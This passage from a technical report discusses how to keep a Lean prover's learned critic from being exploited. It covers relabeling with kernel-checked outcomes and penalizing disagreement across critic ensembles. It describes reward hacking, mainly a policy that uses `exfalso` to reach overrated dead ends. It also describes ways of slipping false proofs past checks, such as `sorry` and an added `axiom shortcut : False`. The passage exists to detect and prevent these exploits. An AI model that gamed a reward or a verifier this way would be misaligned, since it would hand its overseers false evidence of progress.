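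The attacks also worked on large public reward models. Human judges confirmed 100% of the attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter model gave them to responses without punctuation.

Chat policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the retrained reward models as with ordinary ones. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar.

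In Lean, the kernel could replace the second reward model. An adversarial prover would start from real theorems and apply legal tactics. Its reward would be the critic's value for the state it reached, given only if the kernel accepted a refutation of that state. Every rewarded example would then be a proven dead end. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it. A refutation avoids this because it doesn't depend on their scores. This approach would still miss dead ends that the refuter can't refute.

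The lack of variety could be worse in Lean than in chat, because `exfalso` applies to every goal. Once an adversary found it, training would do little to push it toward other exploits. Rewarding the adversary only for states unlike those already collected would increase variety, as would disallowing `exfalso` in the round after the critic learns to rate it correctly.

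## Relabeling the critic's data with kernel-verified outcomes

Labels for hard negatives describe the prover that produced them. As training continues, the prover learns to finish proofs it used to fail, and it reaches states that the critic's data doesn't contain. Relabeling replaces the critic's old training targets with the outcomes of new proof attempts, which the kernel checks. One round works like this:

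1. Freeze the critic.
2. Sample proof states, some from recent training and some from earlier.
3. Run the current prover several times from each state, always with the same search budget.
4. Send the completed proofs to the kernel and check what they depend on.
5. Replace each state's old target with the new result, and record the date, prover version and budget.
6. Retrain the critic.
7. Compare the old and new critics on theorems that neither has trained on.
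8. Deploy the new critic only if it predicts success better there.

Suppose 60 of the 2,000 states in a round came from using `exfalso` without a contradiction, and the critic rates them 0.80. (These numbers are illustrative, as are any later ones not attributed to a named study.) All eight attempts from each state fail, for a total of 480 failures, so the soft-label formula used for hard negatives gives each state a target of 0.10. If the retrained critic learns this target, `exfalso` lowers the value of a + b = b + a from 0.30 to 0.10 and no longer looks like progress. This correction doesn't require anyone to recognise `exfalso` as an exploit, but it does require the sample to include states where it was used this way.

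### What the target means

The critic could learn whether a state is provable, which a kernel-checked proof or refutation settles permanently as long as the definitions in the statement stay the same. But provability is a poor measure of progress, because every state on the way from a true theorem to its finished proof is provable. A perfect critic of this kind would give all these states a value of 1. It would penalize `exfalso` but would not reward getting closer to a proof.

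The probability of success under the current policy measures progress, but it changes whenever the policy does. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of a set of historical International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that rate even with far more search. A success rate measured early in such a run would be much too low by the end.

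Success rates can also fall. If the policy starts applying `exfalso` in nine out of ten attempts at a + b = b + a, it will rarely prove the theorem, and relabeling will give a low target to a good state. The state after `exfalso` will still get a lower target, but the difference between the two will shrink. Running the attempts with a copy of the prover saved before the exploit spread avoids this problem, although the labels then won't reflect anything the prover has learned since.

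A critic can also predict the number of steps remaining. These labels tend to become too high, because the shortest known proof from a state can only get shorter. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning led their prover to take more direct routes to a proof, which would make an early version's step counts too high for a later one. No number of steps leads from a dead end to a proof, so this critic needs a separate label for failure.

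### Values learned from a prover's own searches

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* describes Evariste, a Meta AI prover whose critic learns entirely from the prover's own searches. When a search ends, each solved state gets a target of 1. A state gets 0 if every tactic the policy sampled there either failed or led to a state that also gets 0. If the search visited a state many times without reaching either result, the target is the average value the search computed for its preferred tactic there.

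The paper compares this choice with two alternatives. It tested them on Metamath, a proof assistant based on string substitution, and on Equations, a simpler environment for proving mathematical identities:

| Target for undecided states | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value from the search | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| 0, the same as failed states | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
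| No critic | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

The Metamath figures are for eight searches per theorem, while the Equations figures count every identity the prover solved at any point in training. On Equations, treating undecided states as failures was worse than having no critic, which is strong evidence against giving every unsolved state a hard zero, although the choice hardly mattered on Metamath.

Except where a search has solved a state or ruled it out, however, its average value comes from the critic's own values for states further down the tree, so it is not a verified outcome. Suppose every state that a search reaches after `exfalso` still has the goal `False`, and the critic rates them all 0.80. The average is then 0.80, and the next round of training reinforces the critic's mistake. The search would rule out the `exfalso` state only if all the sampled tactics failed, but Lean will nearly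 always accept at least one, such as a tactic that adds 0 = 0 to the hypotheses.

Evariste can also give a provable state a target of 0 if the policy happens to sample only bad tactics there, so a zero of this kind is much weaker evidence than a refutation.

Hubert and colleagues train AlphaProof's value estimate only on completed proofs and disproofs, and discard attempts that produce neither. A disproof is a proof of the negated statement, so every state in the data is provable. The training targets are therefore all based on verified proofs, but they include no dead ends, as with other critics trained only on successes.

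In both systems, the value estimate guides the search but isn't used to reward the policy. The policy learns by imitating tactics from verified proofs, so an overrated dead end wastes search time without directly making the policy more likely to go there. Newer provers have kept this arrangement. Kripner and Straka closely follow AlphaProof's search, and their reward depends on the depth of the finished proof tree, which a critic can't inflate. Wang and colleagues train a combined policy and value model over repeated rounds of search. These systems show how to collect labels, but they can't show whether new labels are enough to protect a critic whose values are used as reward.

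### Choosing which states to relabel

Suppose the prover has visited 100,000 states, the critic rates 5,000 of them above 0.75, and there is enough compute to relabel 2,000. Three ways of choosing them would give these samples:

| Sampling method | States above 0.75 | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | about 100 | about 1,900 |
| 2,000 from the highest-scored group | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 at random and 1,000 from the highest-scored group | about 1,050 | about 950 |

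Random sampling represents all states fairly, but it provides few examples of the states where overestimates do the most damage. Sampling only the highest-scored states finds many overestimates and no underestimates, so retraining on the results could make the critic too pessimistic everywhere.

The mixture covers both, but the highest-scored states are heavily overrepresented. Each has an expected 0.21 selections, 0.01 from the random half and 0.20 from the other half, compared with 0.01 for every other state. Weighting each state by the inverse of its selection rate, about 4.8 for the highest-scored states and 100 for the rest, restores the original proportions. The 1,050 highest-scored states then count as about 5,000, and the other 950 count as 95,000.

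Such unequal weights make averages noisier, so the mixture estimates the overall success rate only about as precisely as a random sample of 1,050 states would. This loss of precision is usually acceptable because the mixture has about ten times as many highly scored states as the random sample.

Weights can't correct for states that had no chance of being selected. The search in *VERITAS* drops any state that its critic classifies as infeasible. A prover that prunes this way should set aside a random sample of the pruned states for relabeling.

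It also makes sense to spend more attempts on labels that could still change. AlphaProof chooses its training problems in roughly this way. According to Hubert and colleagues, a statement has a selection weight of 1 if AlphaProof has attempted it fewer than eight times or has had mixed results. The weight falls to 0.1 if the statement stays unsolved, to 0.001 after 12 consecutive proofs, and to zero after a disproof. A relabeling round could use similar weights, as long as it corrects for them as it does for the mixture.

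AlphaProof's search budgets are less suitable for relabeling. They start at 250 simulations and grow by 17% with each recent failure, up to a maximum of 16,000. After eight failures the budget is about 3.5 times its original size, so a success at that point doesn't show that the policy has improved.

### The cost of a round

Running eight attempts from each of 2,000 states, at 30 CPU-seconds per attempt, takes about 133 CPU-hours. A 64-core machine would need a little over two hours, plus the time for the policy network to propose tactics.

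Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a state's success rate. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/8), which reaches about 0.18 at p = 0.5. A state with a true success rate of 0.20 has a 17% chance of failing all eight attempts, and a state with a rate of 0.05 has a 66% chance.

The same compute could cover one attempt from each of 16,000 states. Each label would be much noisier, but a critic trained on ones and zeros learns the average outcome for similar states, so individual labels don't have to be precise. Repeated attempts are best kept for held-out validation states and suspected hard negatives.

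A prover normally stops when it finds a proof, which can bias the labels. Suppose the code stops after the first success and labels the state with one divided by the number of attempts. For a state with a true success rate of 0.20 and a limit of eight attempts, this estimate averages 0.39. The code therefore has to run all eight attempts even if the first one succeeds.

The attempts also need different random seeds, or the search may repeat itself. Evariste goes further and draws new search settings for every attempt. On Equations, this proved 78.1% of the identities, compared with 73.8% for fixed settings, while the Metamath results were mixed. Varying the settings may help find proofs, but it makes success rates harder to interpret because they no longer refer to a single search budget.

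### Keeping false proofs out of the labels

A wrong label of 1 can do more damage than a wrong label of 0, because the prover can learn to repeat whatever produced it. If a trick gets false proofs accepted for every goal, the measured success rate rises to match the critic value, closing the value gap even though the prover has proved nothing.

The simplest trick is to use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file that contains it and issues only a warning. In an online discussion that touched on faulty proofs from a DeepSeek prover (Rute and Kudryashov, 2025), Kudryashov thought DeepSeek would have caught the problem by compiling the final proofs in the usual way. A relabeling program has to treat the warning as a failure because nobody will read it.

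Lean also lets a file declare its own axioms, which the kernel accepts as assumptions:

```
axiom shortcut : False

example (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a + 1 :=
  shortcut.elim
```

The theorem is false, but Lean accepts the proof. With this axiom available, the `exfalso` state is one step from completion. Hubert and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms (propositional extensionality, choice and quotients) and check every proof and disproof for any other axioms.

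The prover must also have proved the right statement. Proving the wrong one is a particular risk in relabeling because the attempts start partway through a proof. If the code prints a state as text and turns that text into a new theorem, it can lose information about types. For example, 1 − 2 = 0 is true for Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, but false for integers. It is safer to replay the tactics that led to the state, let the prover continue from there, and check the finished proof against the original theorem.

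When AlphaProof splits a state with several goals into independent subgoals, it temporarily closes all but one of them with a private axiom, so a proof of the remaining subgoal can't give the whole state a label of 1.

Two tools on Reservoir, Lean's package index, can do most of this checking. Comparator takes a file with the original theorem, a file with the proposed proof and a list of permitted axioms. SafeVerify also compares a proof with a reference file, and it allows only the three standard axioms.

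Independent rechecking covers cases where a proof never went through the kernel properly. Lean's reference manual describes lean4checker, a tool that sends the contents of a compiled file through the kernel again. This catches tactics that add theorems without checking them, but it doesn't protect against a deliberately corrupted compiled file. A second checker can also guard against kernel bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents one that can verify all of Lean's mathematical library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel.

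Only successful attempts need rechecking, so this step takes little compute. If 40% of the 16,000 attempts in a round succeed and each recheck takes two CPU-seconds, the total is less than four CPU-hours.

Failure labels can also be wrong because the Lean process crashed or the machine was overloaded. AlphaProof limits each tactic by both clock time and Lean's count of computational steps. For relabeling, the step count is the better limit because it doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. The code should repeat any attempt that ended in a crash, since a crash provides no evidence about the state.

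### Updating a critic that pays reward

The best evidence on updating a learned reward during training comes from informal mathematics and programming. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which rewards a language model for every token (a word or part of a word) and updates the reward model at every training step. A program checks whether each final answer is correct, and the reward model is trained only on the results.

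The reward model is itself a language model. Its score for a response y is

**r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))**

where π(y) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the response, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is 0.05. Training raises the score of correct responses and lowers the score of incorrect ones. The logarithm turns the probability of a whole response into a sum with one term per token, and each term becomes that token's reward. A token to which the reward model gives twice the reference probability earns about 0.035.

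Training the reward model on final-answer labels avoids the most compute-intensive part of relabeling, because every response the policy produces in training already has such a label. Cui and colleagues estimate that labeling individual steps through repeated attempts requires about ten times as many sampled solutions. However, a failed response's label doesn't show which step went wrong, so the reward model has to learn this from many examples.

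To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 500,000 extra examples, then kept it fixed in one run and updated it on the policy's latest responses in another. The fixed model was initially good at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but it became less accurate as the policy changed. The updated model became more accurate during training, and its policy scored higher on the benchmarks. The best run used none of the extra examples and started the reward model as a copy of the initial policy. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting both from the same model reduces the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses.

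The most direct support for relabeling comes from comparing fixed and updated versions of the same reward model. The fixed model declined despite its large initial dataset, which shows that updates are still needed when the initial dataset is large.

PRIME also outperformed training that rewarded only correct answers. After 240 training steps, the average score on seven benchmarks was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% without the token rewards. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, and updating the reward model accounted for nearly all of the extra time. PRIME still saved time overall because it needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training accuracy.

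PRIME's token rewards lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Each reward is the change in a running score, so the rewards from any token onwards add up to the final score minus the score just before that token. The guarantee requires a final score of zero, which would leave only the negative of the earlier score. Cui and colleagues tested this variant, which they described as using the model to estimate values instead of rewards, and it did much worse than the standard version. The improvement therefore depended on the final score, which also lets the policy gain reward from an overrated response, so keeping the reward model up to date is especially important.

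For a Lean prover, the kernel could replace the program that checks answers. But PRIME trains only on problems of intermediate difficulty for the current policy. If every attempt at a hard theorem ended in `exfalso`, the theorem would drop out of that training step, so neither the policy nor the reward model would learn from it. This would block the exploit where it is most rewarding, but it would also exclude the theorems that most need a progress reward.

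### How often to update the critic

Evariste's searches load new versions of the policy and critic every five minutes. On Equations, this proved more identities over time than updating every hour, every six hours or never. The policy and critic share weights and changed together, so we can't tell how much the critic contributed. Frequent changes were also less risky for Evariste than for a prover that receives the critic's value as reward, because a new critic changes where Evariste searches but not what counts as success.

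When the critic's value is used as a reward, each update to the critic changes what the policy is trained to do. Suppose retraining on a new sample of 2,000 states shifts individual values by 0.05 through chance alone. With a shaping weight of 0.1, this changes the reward by 0.005, which hardly matters next to the reward of 1 for a proof. But when every attempt at a theorem fails, these differences determine which attempts training reinforces, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies them. The policy could end up optimizing for a different random error after every round.

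PRIME shows that updating a reward model at every step can still work. Cui and colleagues ran it for 800 training steps and saw steady improvement. They used a small learning rate, so the reward model changed gradually, which is probably safer than fully retraining the critic and then replacing it.

A designer can also smooth the change by combining 90% of the old value with 10% of the new one, but this slows down repairs. If the `exfalso` state starts at 0.80 and every new critic rates it zero, it takes 22 updates for the value to fall below 0.08. The code can avoid this delay for states with a kernel-checked refutation by keeping a list of them and setting their values to zero immediately.

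One new proof attempt from each of 200 states in the previous round can show when the labels need replacing, and takes less than two CPU-hours in total. If the success rate on those states has risen from 0.41 to 0.55, the old labels are too low by about 0.14 on average. If each original label used eight attempts, the standard error of this change is at most about 0.04, so the rise is unlikely to be noise.

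The critic also needs old data. Evariste keeps its critic's examples in a fixed-size queue and discards the oldest when the queue is full. In a prover that receives the critic's value as reward, this could bring back an old exploit. Once the critic rates `exfalso` correctly, the policy stops using it, so new `exfalso` states stop arriving. After the old ones leave the queue, the critic may start to overrate such states again, and the policy could again gain reward by using `exfalso`.

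Hubert and colleagues give AlphaProof a much larger memory, which holds 60 million state-tactic pairs from its proofs and disproofs. They draw 10% of each training batch from human-written proofs. When they train AlphaProof further on variants of a single hard problem, they raise the share of data from outside that problem's searches to 25%.

When a prover is trained with its critic as a reward, the critic's permanent and temporary labels should be handled differently. Refuted states can stay in the critic's training data indefinitely, with some included in every retraining, because their labels will never change. Unsolved states and success rates from old attempts need new attempts before reuse, because they may reflect what an earlier prover could do.

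## Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Relabeling corrects the critic on the kinds of states that the last round sampled, but the prover keeps training between rounds and soon reaches other kinds. The critic assigns values to those states too, with no indication of whether any data supports them. Training an ensemble, which is a set of several critics, can provide that indication. Their values tend to agree where the data determines the answer and to differ where it doesn't, so the training code can give less reward for states on which the critics disagree.

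### Combining several critics

The simplest ensemble is the same network trained five times on the same labels with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. The code then has five values for each state and has to turn them into one. It can take their mean, their minimum, or

**m − λσ**

where m is the mean of the values, σ is their standard deviation, and λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty.

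The table applies these rules to two states. In the first, the prover has used a lemma that is rare in the training data. The second is the earlier `exfalso` state, which has no proof. (These values are illustrative, as are all later ones not attributed to a named study.)

| | Rare lemma | `exfalso` |
|---|---|---|
| Critic values | 0.82, 0.79, 0.35, 0.30, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.82, 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.80 |
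| Standard deviation | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation (λ = 1) | 0.37 | 0.79 |

The penalty lowers the first state's value from 0.60 to 0.37, as intended. It barely changes the second state's value because all five critics make the same mistake.

Taking the minimum of the critics' values requires no λ, but the penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. If the values are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below. The penalty in m − λσ depends much less on the number of critics.

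Some papers, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation, so their values of λ don't transfer directly to the standard-deviation rule. With λ = 0.5, the rare-lemma state would lose 0.11 under the standard-deviation rule but only 0.03 under the variance rule.

The critics also have to use the same scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that when a reward model is trained on comparisons, adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change the training loss. The minimum across models would then mostly reflect which model had the lowest constant. They fixed this with a small extra training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Critics trained to rank proof states have the same problem,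 which is another reason to convert their scores to success rates before taking the minimum.

### Errors that all the critics share

Each critic's error has a part that all the critics share and a part of its own. If the two parts are independent, the error of the mean of J critics has variance

**variance of the shared part + (variance of the critics' own parts) / J**

Adding critics shrinks only the second term. Disagreement also comes only from that term, so a penalty based on disagreement can't detect errors the critics share.

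Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without further assumptions, no calculation on the critics' scores can detect errors that all the critics share. Five scores near 0.80 could come from accurate critics scoring a state from which the prover finishes the proof 80% of the time, or from critics that all overrate a dead end by about 0.80. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as results from an exact verifier. In Lean, that means proof attempts and refutations that the kernel checks.

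If the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ, then J critics reduce the error of the mean only as much as

**J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)**

independent ones would. This is the same calculation that reduced 400 dependent states to about 73. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four learned judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the test measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

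Averaging several critics reduces selection bias even if their errors are only partly independent. In the earlier example with 20 tactics, each with a true chance of success of 0.30, the top-rated tactic had an average rating of about 0.49. Averaging five critics with independent errors would lower that rating to about 0.38. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.44.

For roughly normal errors, Afrin and Shihab bound the average overstatement of the best-rated of K candidates by √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the combined error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when quality is normally distributed, the gain from a perfect choice among K candidates also grows at the rate √(2 log K). A wider search therefore raises both the possible gain and the possible overstatement, and a designer can improve the ratio only by reducing the error.

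A disagreement penalty can make exploiting a shared error slightly more attractive. In the earlier reward calculation with w = 0.5, `exfalso` beat an honest attempt whose chance of success was below about 0.19. Suppose the critics disagree about the states where honest attempts get stuck, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so that λ = 1 lowers the value of those states from 0.30 to 0.20. The `exfalso` state still has a value of 0.79 after the penalty. Failed honest attempts now earn less while the exploit earns about the same, so the threshold rises to about 0.21.

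### Experiments with chat models

The two best-known studies of reward model ensembles, both from 2023, reach different conclusions. Coste and colleagues reused Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

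In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimization when responses were scored by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty. Scoring by the plain mean led to overoptimization with noisy labels, since one model that badly overrates a response can raise the average.

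Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a penalty with weight 0.01 for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and at that weight the policy improved much less. Four or five models worked noticeably better than three, with little difference between four and five.

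The experiments also show that a policy moves towards outputs on which the models disagree if disagreement isn't penalised. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew by about 2.5 times while a policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty (λ = 0.1).

Eisenstein and colleagues varied pretraining as well as the seed of the final training stage. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they often ranked different responses highest. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they didn't.

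The next table gives results for choosing the best of 64 summaries with the largest models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original policy.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five from one pretraining run, mean | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs, mean | 90.0% |
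| The same five, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% |
| The same five, minimum | 88.3% |

Ensembling models from different pretraining runs helped more than ensembling models trained with different seeds. The rule for combining their scores mattered less, and cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for smaller models on this task.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited the ensembles. In a chat task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead got shorter and left out numbers. Each habit also appeared when the policy trained against individual members of the ensemble, so combining them gave no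 protection against it.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensemble members differ on borderline cases, but a policy in training can move far from the training data, to responses where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The five critics in the table fail on `exfalso` in this way.

The more optimistic result of Coste and colleagues is probably due in part to their label noise. Random flips have no pattern, so models with different seeds are likely to fit them differently, and an ensemble can detect such errors. When human raters share a habit, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, every model learns the same bias. A prover's critics are closer to the second case when they all train on states from successful proofs, because they all lack examples of dead ends.

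### Newer results on mathematics

The closest recent work to a penalized proof-progress critic is the process reward model of Qiao and colleagues. One language model reads the partial solution, and several small output networks, called heads, each estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer. A further network learns from separate validation data which heads to trust for a given partial solution. The method then shifts weight towards the lower estimates by multiplying each head's weight by

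**exp(−v / β)**

where v is the head's estimate and a smaller β means more caution. With equal starting weights and β = 0.2, the rare-lemma state would get 0.38, almost the same as with λ = 1, and the `exfalso` state would get 0.80. When the estimates are close together, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by β, so this is a relative of the variance penalty and misses the same shared errors.

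On four benchmarks of problems with images, the method lowered the average Brier score from 0.209 for an ordinary process reward model to 0.173. When only overestimates were counted, the score fell from 0.195 to 0.148. Using the method to choose the best of 16 solutions gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary model and 54.3% for a majority vote without a reward model. The method improved calibration substantially but accuracy only slightly, and the experiments did not train a policy against its scores.

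Qiao and colleagues shift the estimates downwards to correct the overestimates that a weaker policy causes. But a prover usually gets stronger during training, so the critic's estimates on familiar states would already tend to be too low, and the shift would lower them further.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges on school-level maths problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the judges chose one. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, about 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. Taking the minimum score and penalizing uncertainty both reached 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. Only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, so this is a poor test of small differences. Still, the result is consistent with Eisenstein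 and colleagues' finding that having several models matters more than the rule for combining them.

Uncertainty can also be estimated without an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo et al., 2025) does this for language models that judge the steps of a mathematical solution. Its measure, CoT Entropy, tracked the judge's uncertainty better than earlier methods and made verification more robust. But an uncertainty measure for a single judge can miss errors that the judge makes confidently, much as ensemble disagreement misses errors that all the critics share.

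### Making the critics different

An ensemble can only reveal errors that its members don't share, so the way the critics differ matters more than how many there are.

| What differs | Main cost | Errors the critics still share |
|---|---|---|
| Output heads on one network | Very little | Anything the common network fails to represent |
| Random seeds in final training | One training run per critic | Errors from pretraining and from the labels |
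| Parts of the training data | Less data for each critic | Gaps that run through the whole dataset |
| Pretraining runs | The most compute by far | Errors from the labels |
| Architectures | Setting up and calibrating each model | Errors from the labels |
| Input representations | A separate critic for each kind of input | Errors from the labels |

An ensemble takes the least compute when its members are heads on one shared network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a chat reward model with three heads gave gold scores similar to those of three separate models. It needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three. Such heads can end up nearly identical, so Qiao and colleagues add a small, fixed random network to each one, which keeps their outputs different where the data doesn't force them to agree. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports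 that earlier work found LoRA ensembles, which train a small set of added weights for each member, more resistant to reward hacking than simple heads.

Training each critic on a different part of the data makes the critics more different but also less accurate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds its ensemble from parts of a preference dataset and uses the lowest of the resulting rewards. Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because models trained on less of it perform worse. The data for a prover's critics should again be split by theorem.

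Few teams can afford to pretrain five models. Starting from public models of different families is a practical substitute, although there is little evidence for it. Each of Afrin and Shihab's two-model ensembles used models from a single family, so their results can't show whether mixing families helps.

The same proof state can be presented in several ways, which gives an ensemble a kind of variety that chat responses don't offer. Some critics can be given the tactics used so far and others only the current state. A critic that learns to penalize `exfalso` by name has a weakness when used alone, but in an ensemble it would disagree with a critic that sees only the state. The critics can also predict different things. *HunyuanProver* (2024) describes an automated theorem prover that uses three kinds of search guide: the policy's own confidence, a model of the chance of finding a proof, and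 a model of the number of steps left. Their outputs would also need to be converted to success rates.

None of this variety supplies examples of dead ends. If four critics rate the `exfalso` state 0.80 and a fifth, trained on refuted states, rates it 0.05, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.30. Subtracting one standard deviation (λ = 1) gives the state a value of 0.35, less than half its former value. One critic with the right data therefore helps more than four extra seeds. Training all five on the refuted states is better still, because the penalty can then be reserved for mistakes that nobody has found yet.

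### Limited data and failed attempts

A critic value of 0.50 can be uncertain in two senses. The prover may finish the proof from that state in half of its attempts, so the outcome of the next attempt is unpredictable. Or the critic may have been trained on too few similar states to distinguish a success rate of 0.20 from one of 0.80. More labels reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. If the true rate is 0.50, the standard error of its estimate falls from about 0.18 with eight attempts to 0.05 with a hundred, but the next attempt still has a 50% chance of failing.

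The penalty should depend only on uncertainty about a state's success rate, not on the randomness of individual attempts. The outcome of a single attempt with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at p = 0.50. Subtracting this from the predicted success rate would give a state with even odds a value of zero, even if the critic predicted its success rate exactly. States that the prover solves only some of the time are often the most useful for training. A penalty based on disagreement between critics that each predict a success rate avoids this problem, because well-trained critics with enough data would all output 0.50 for a state with even odds.

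Kernel-checked attempts can measure the critics' total error, including the shared part, without confusing it with bad luck. Afrin and Shihab's method for separating the two uses two independent measurements of quality. In a prover, these can be two proof attempts from the same state, with outcomes y₁ and y₂ equal to 1 for a proof and 0 for a failure. If V is the combined critic value, the average of

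**(V − y₁)(V − y₂)**

over many states estimates the mean squared error of V. For the `exfalso` state, both attempts fail and the product is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. For a state that the critics correctly rate at 0.80, the product averages zero, because a lucky or unlucky first attempt says nothing about the second.

The method can estimate the variance of the error more easily than it can guarantee a limit on it. Afrin and Shihab tried to derive a guaranteed limit from 80 pairs of solutions, but the safety margin was about 0.61, much larger than the typical estimate of 0.017. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take around 100,000 pairs.

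### Choosing λ

λ has a statistical interpretation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) defines a cautious reward as the lower end of a confidence interval. If the errors were normal and σ measured all of them, λ = 1.64 would give a lower limit that the true value exceeds 95% of the time. But an ensemble's σ leaves out the error its members share. For the `exfalso` state, the lower limit would be 0.78, while the true value is zero. It is therefore safer to choose λ from measured outcomes.

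The outcomes used to choose λ, the weight on the uncertainty penalty, should come from states that a later policy visits. On the states in their original data, the critics mostly agree, so any λ looks acceptable. Validation loss is also a poor guide to overoptimization. Among the five reward models of Coste and colleagues, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Park and colleagues set aside 500 problems to calibrate their process reward models. A prover's designer likewise needs to set aside theorems for calibration, and also needs states from a policy that has trained against the critics for a while, which a short pilot run can supply.

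The next step is to run new proof attempts from those states, group the states by σ and calculate the value gap in each group, using the unpenalized mean. Suppose the results are:

| Standard deviation among critics | Value gap |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.03 |
| Near 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Near 0.20 | 0.19 |

The gap grows by 0.08 for each 0.10 of disagreement between the critics, so λ = 0.8 would cancel that growth. The remaining 0.03 is an overestimate on states where the critics agree, and no value of λ can remove it. If this overestimate were 0.30, the critics would need new labels, and a larger λ would only penalize the wrong states.

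A second check tests how the critic ranks states, since training depends on their relative values. From each held-out theorem, the designer takes eight states, picks the one with the highest penalized value, and records how often the prover finishes the proof from it. If λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 do equally well, the smaller is better because it discourages less exploration. A coarse search over λ is probably enough, since Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked about equally well for chat models.

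The chosen λ holds only for policies and critics similar to those used to choose it. Retraining the critics changes how much they disagree, so the designer should repeat the measurement after each round of relabeling.

### The cost of pessimism

Critics' estimates diverge on unfamiliar states whether or not those states lead to a proof. Suppose the rare-lemma state in the first table really has a 0.60 chance of success, as the mean suggests. A more familiar route has a mean of 0.45, also correct, and a standard deviation of 0.02. With λ = 1, the familiar route scores 0.43 and the rare lemma 0.37, so the penalty favours the worse route, as it does for any λ above about 0.73.

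The mistake can persist because a prover that stops using the lemma produces no new data about it, so the critics keep disagreeing. Collecting new labels for the disputed states breaks this cycle. The reward for finished proofs also helps correct the mistake, but only on theorems where the prover still sometimes completes the rare route. The penalty does the most harm on hard theorems, which need the most guidance, because unfamiliar states are common there and finished proofs are rare.

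The chat experiments provide some evidence of this drawback. With the largest models of Eisenstein and colleagues, the minimum had a win rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the mean. Coste and colleagues also warn that the minimum can be too conservative.

An overrated state does less harm in the search than in the reward, so a designer can reduce the penalty's drawback by using the ensemble's plain mean to rank states in the search and the penalized value in the reward. The prover would then still explore the rare lemma, and a successful proof would earn its full reward.

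### Penalties and potential-based shaping

The value m − λσ depends only on the state, provided that the critics and λ stay fixed. It can therefore serve as a potential:

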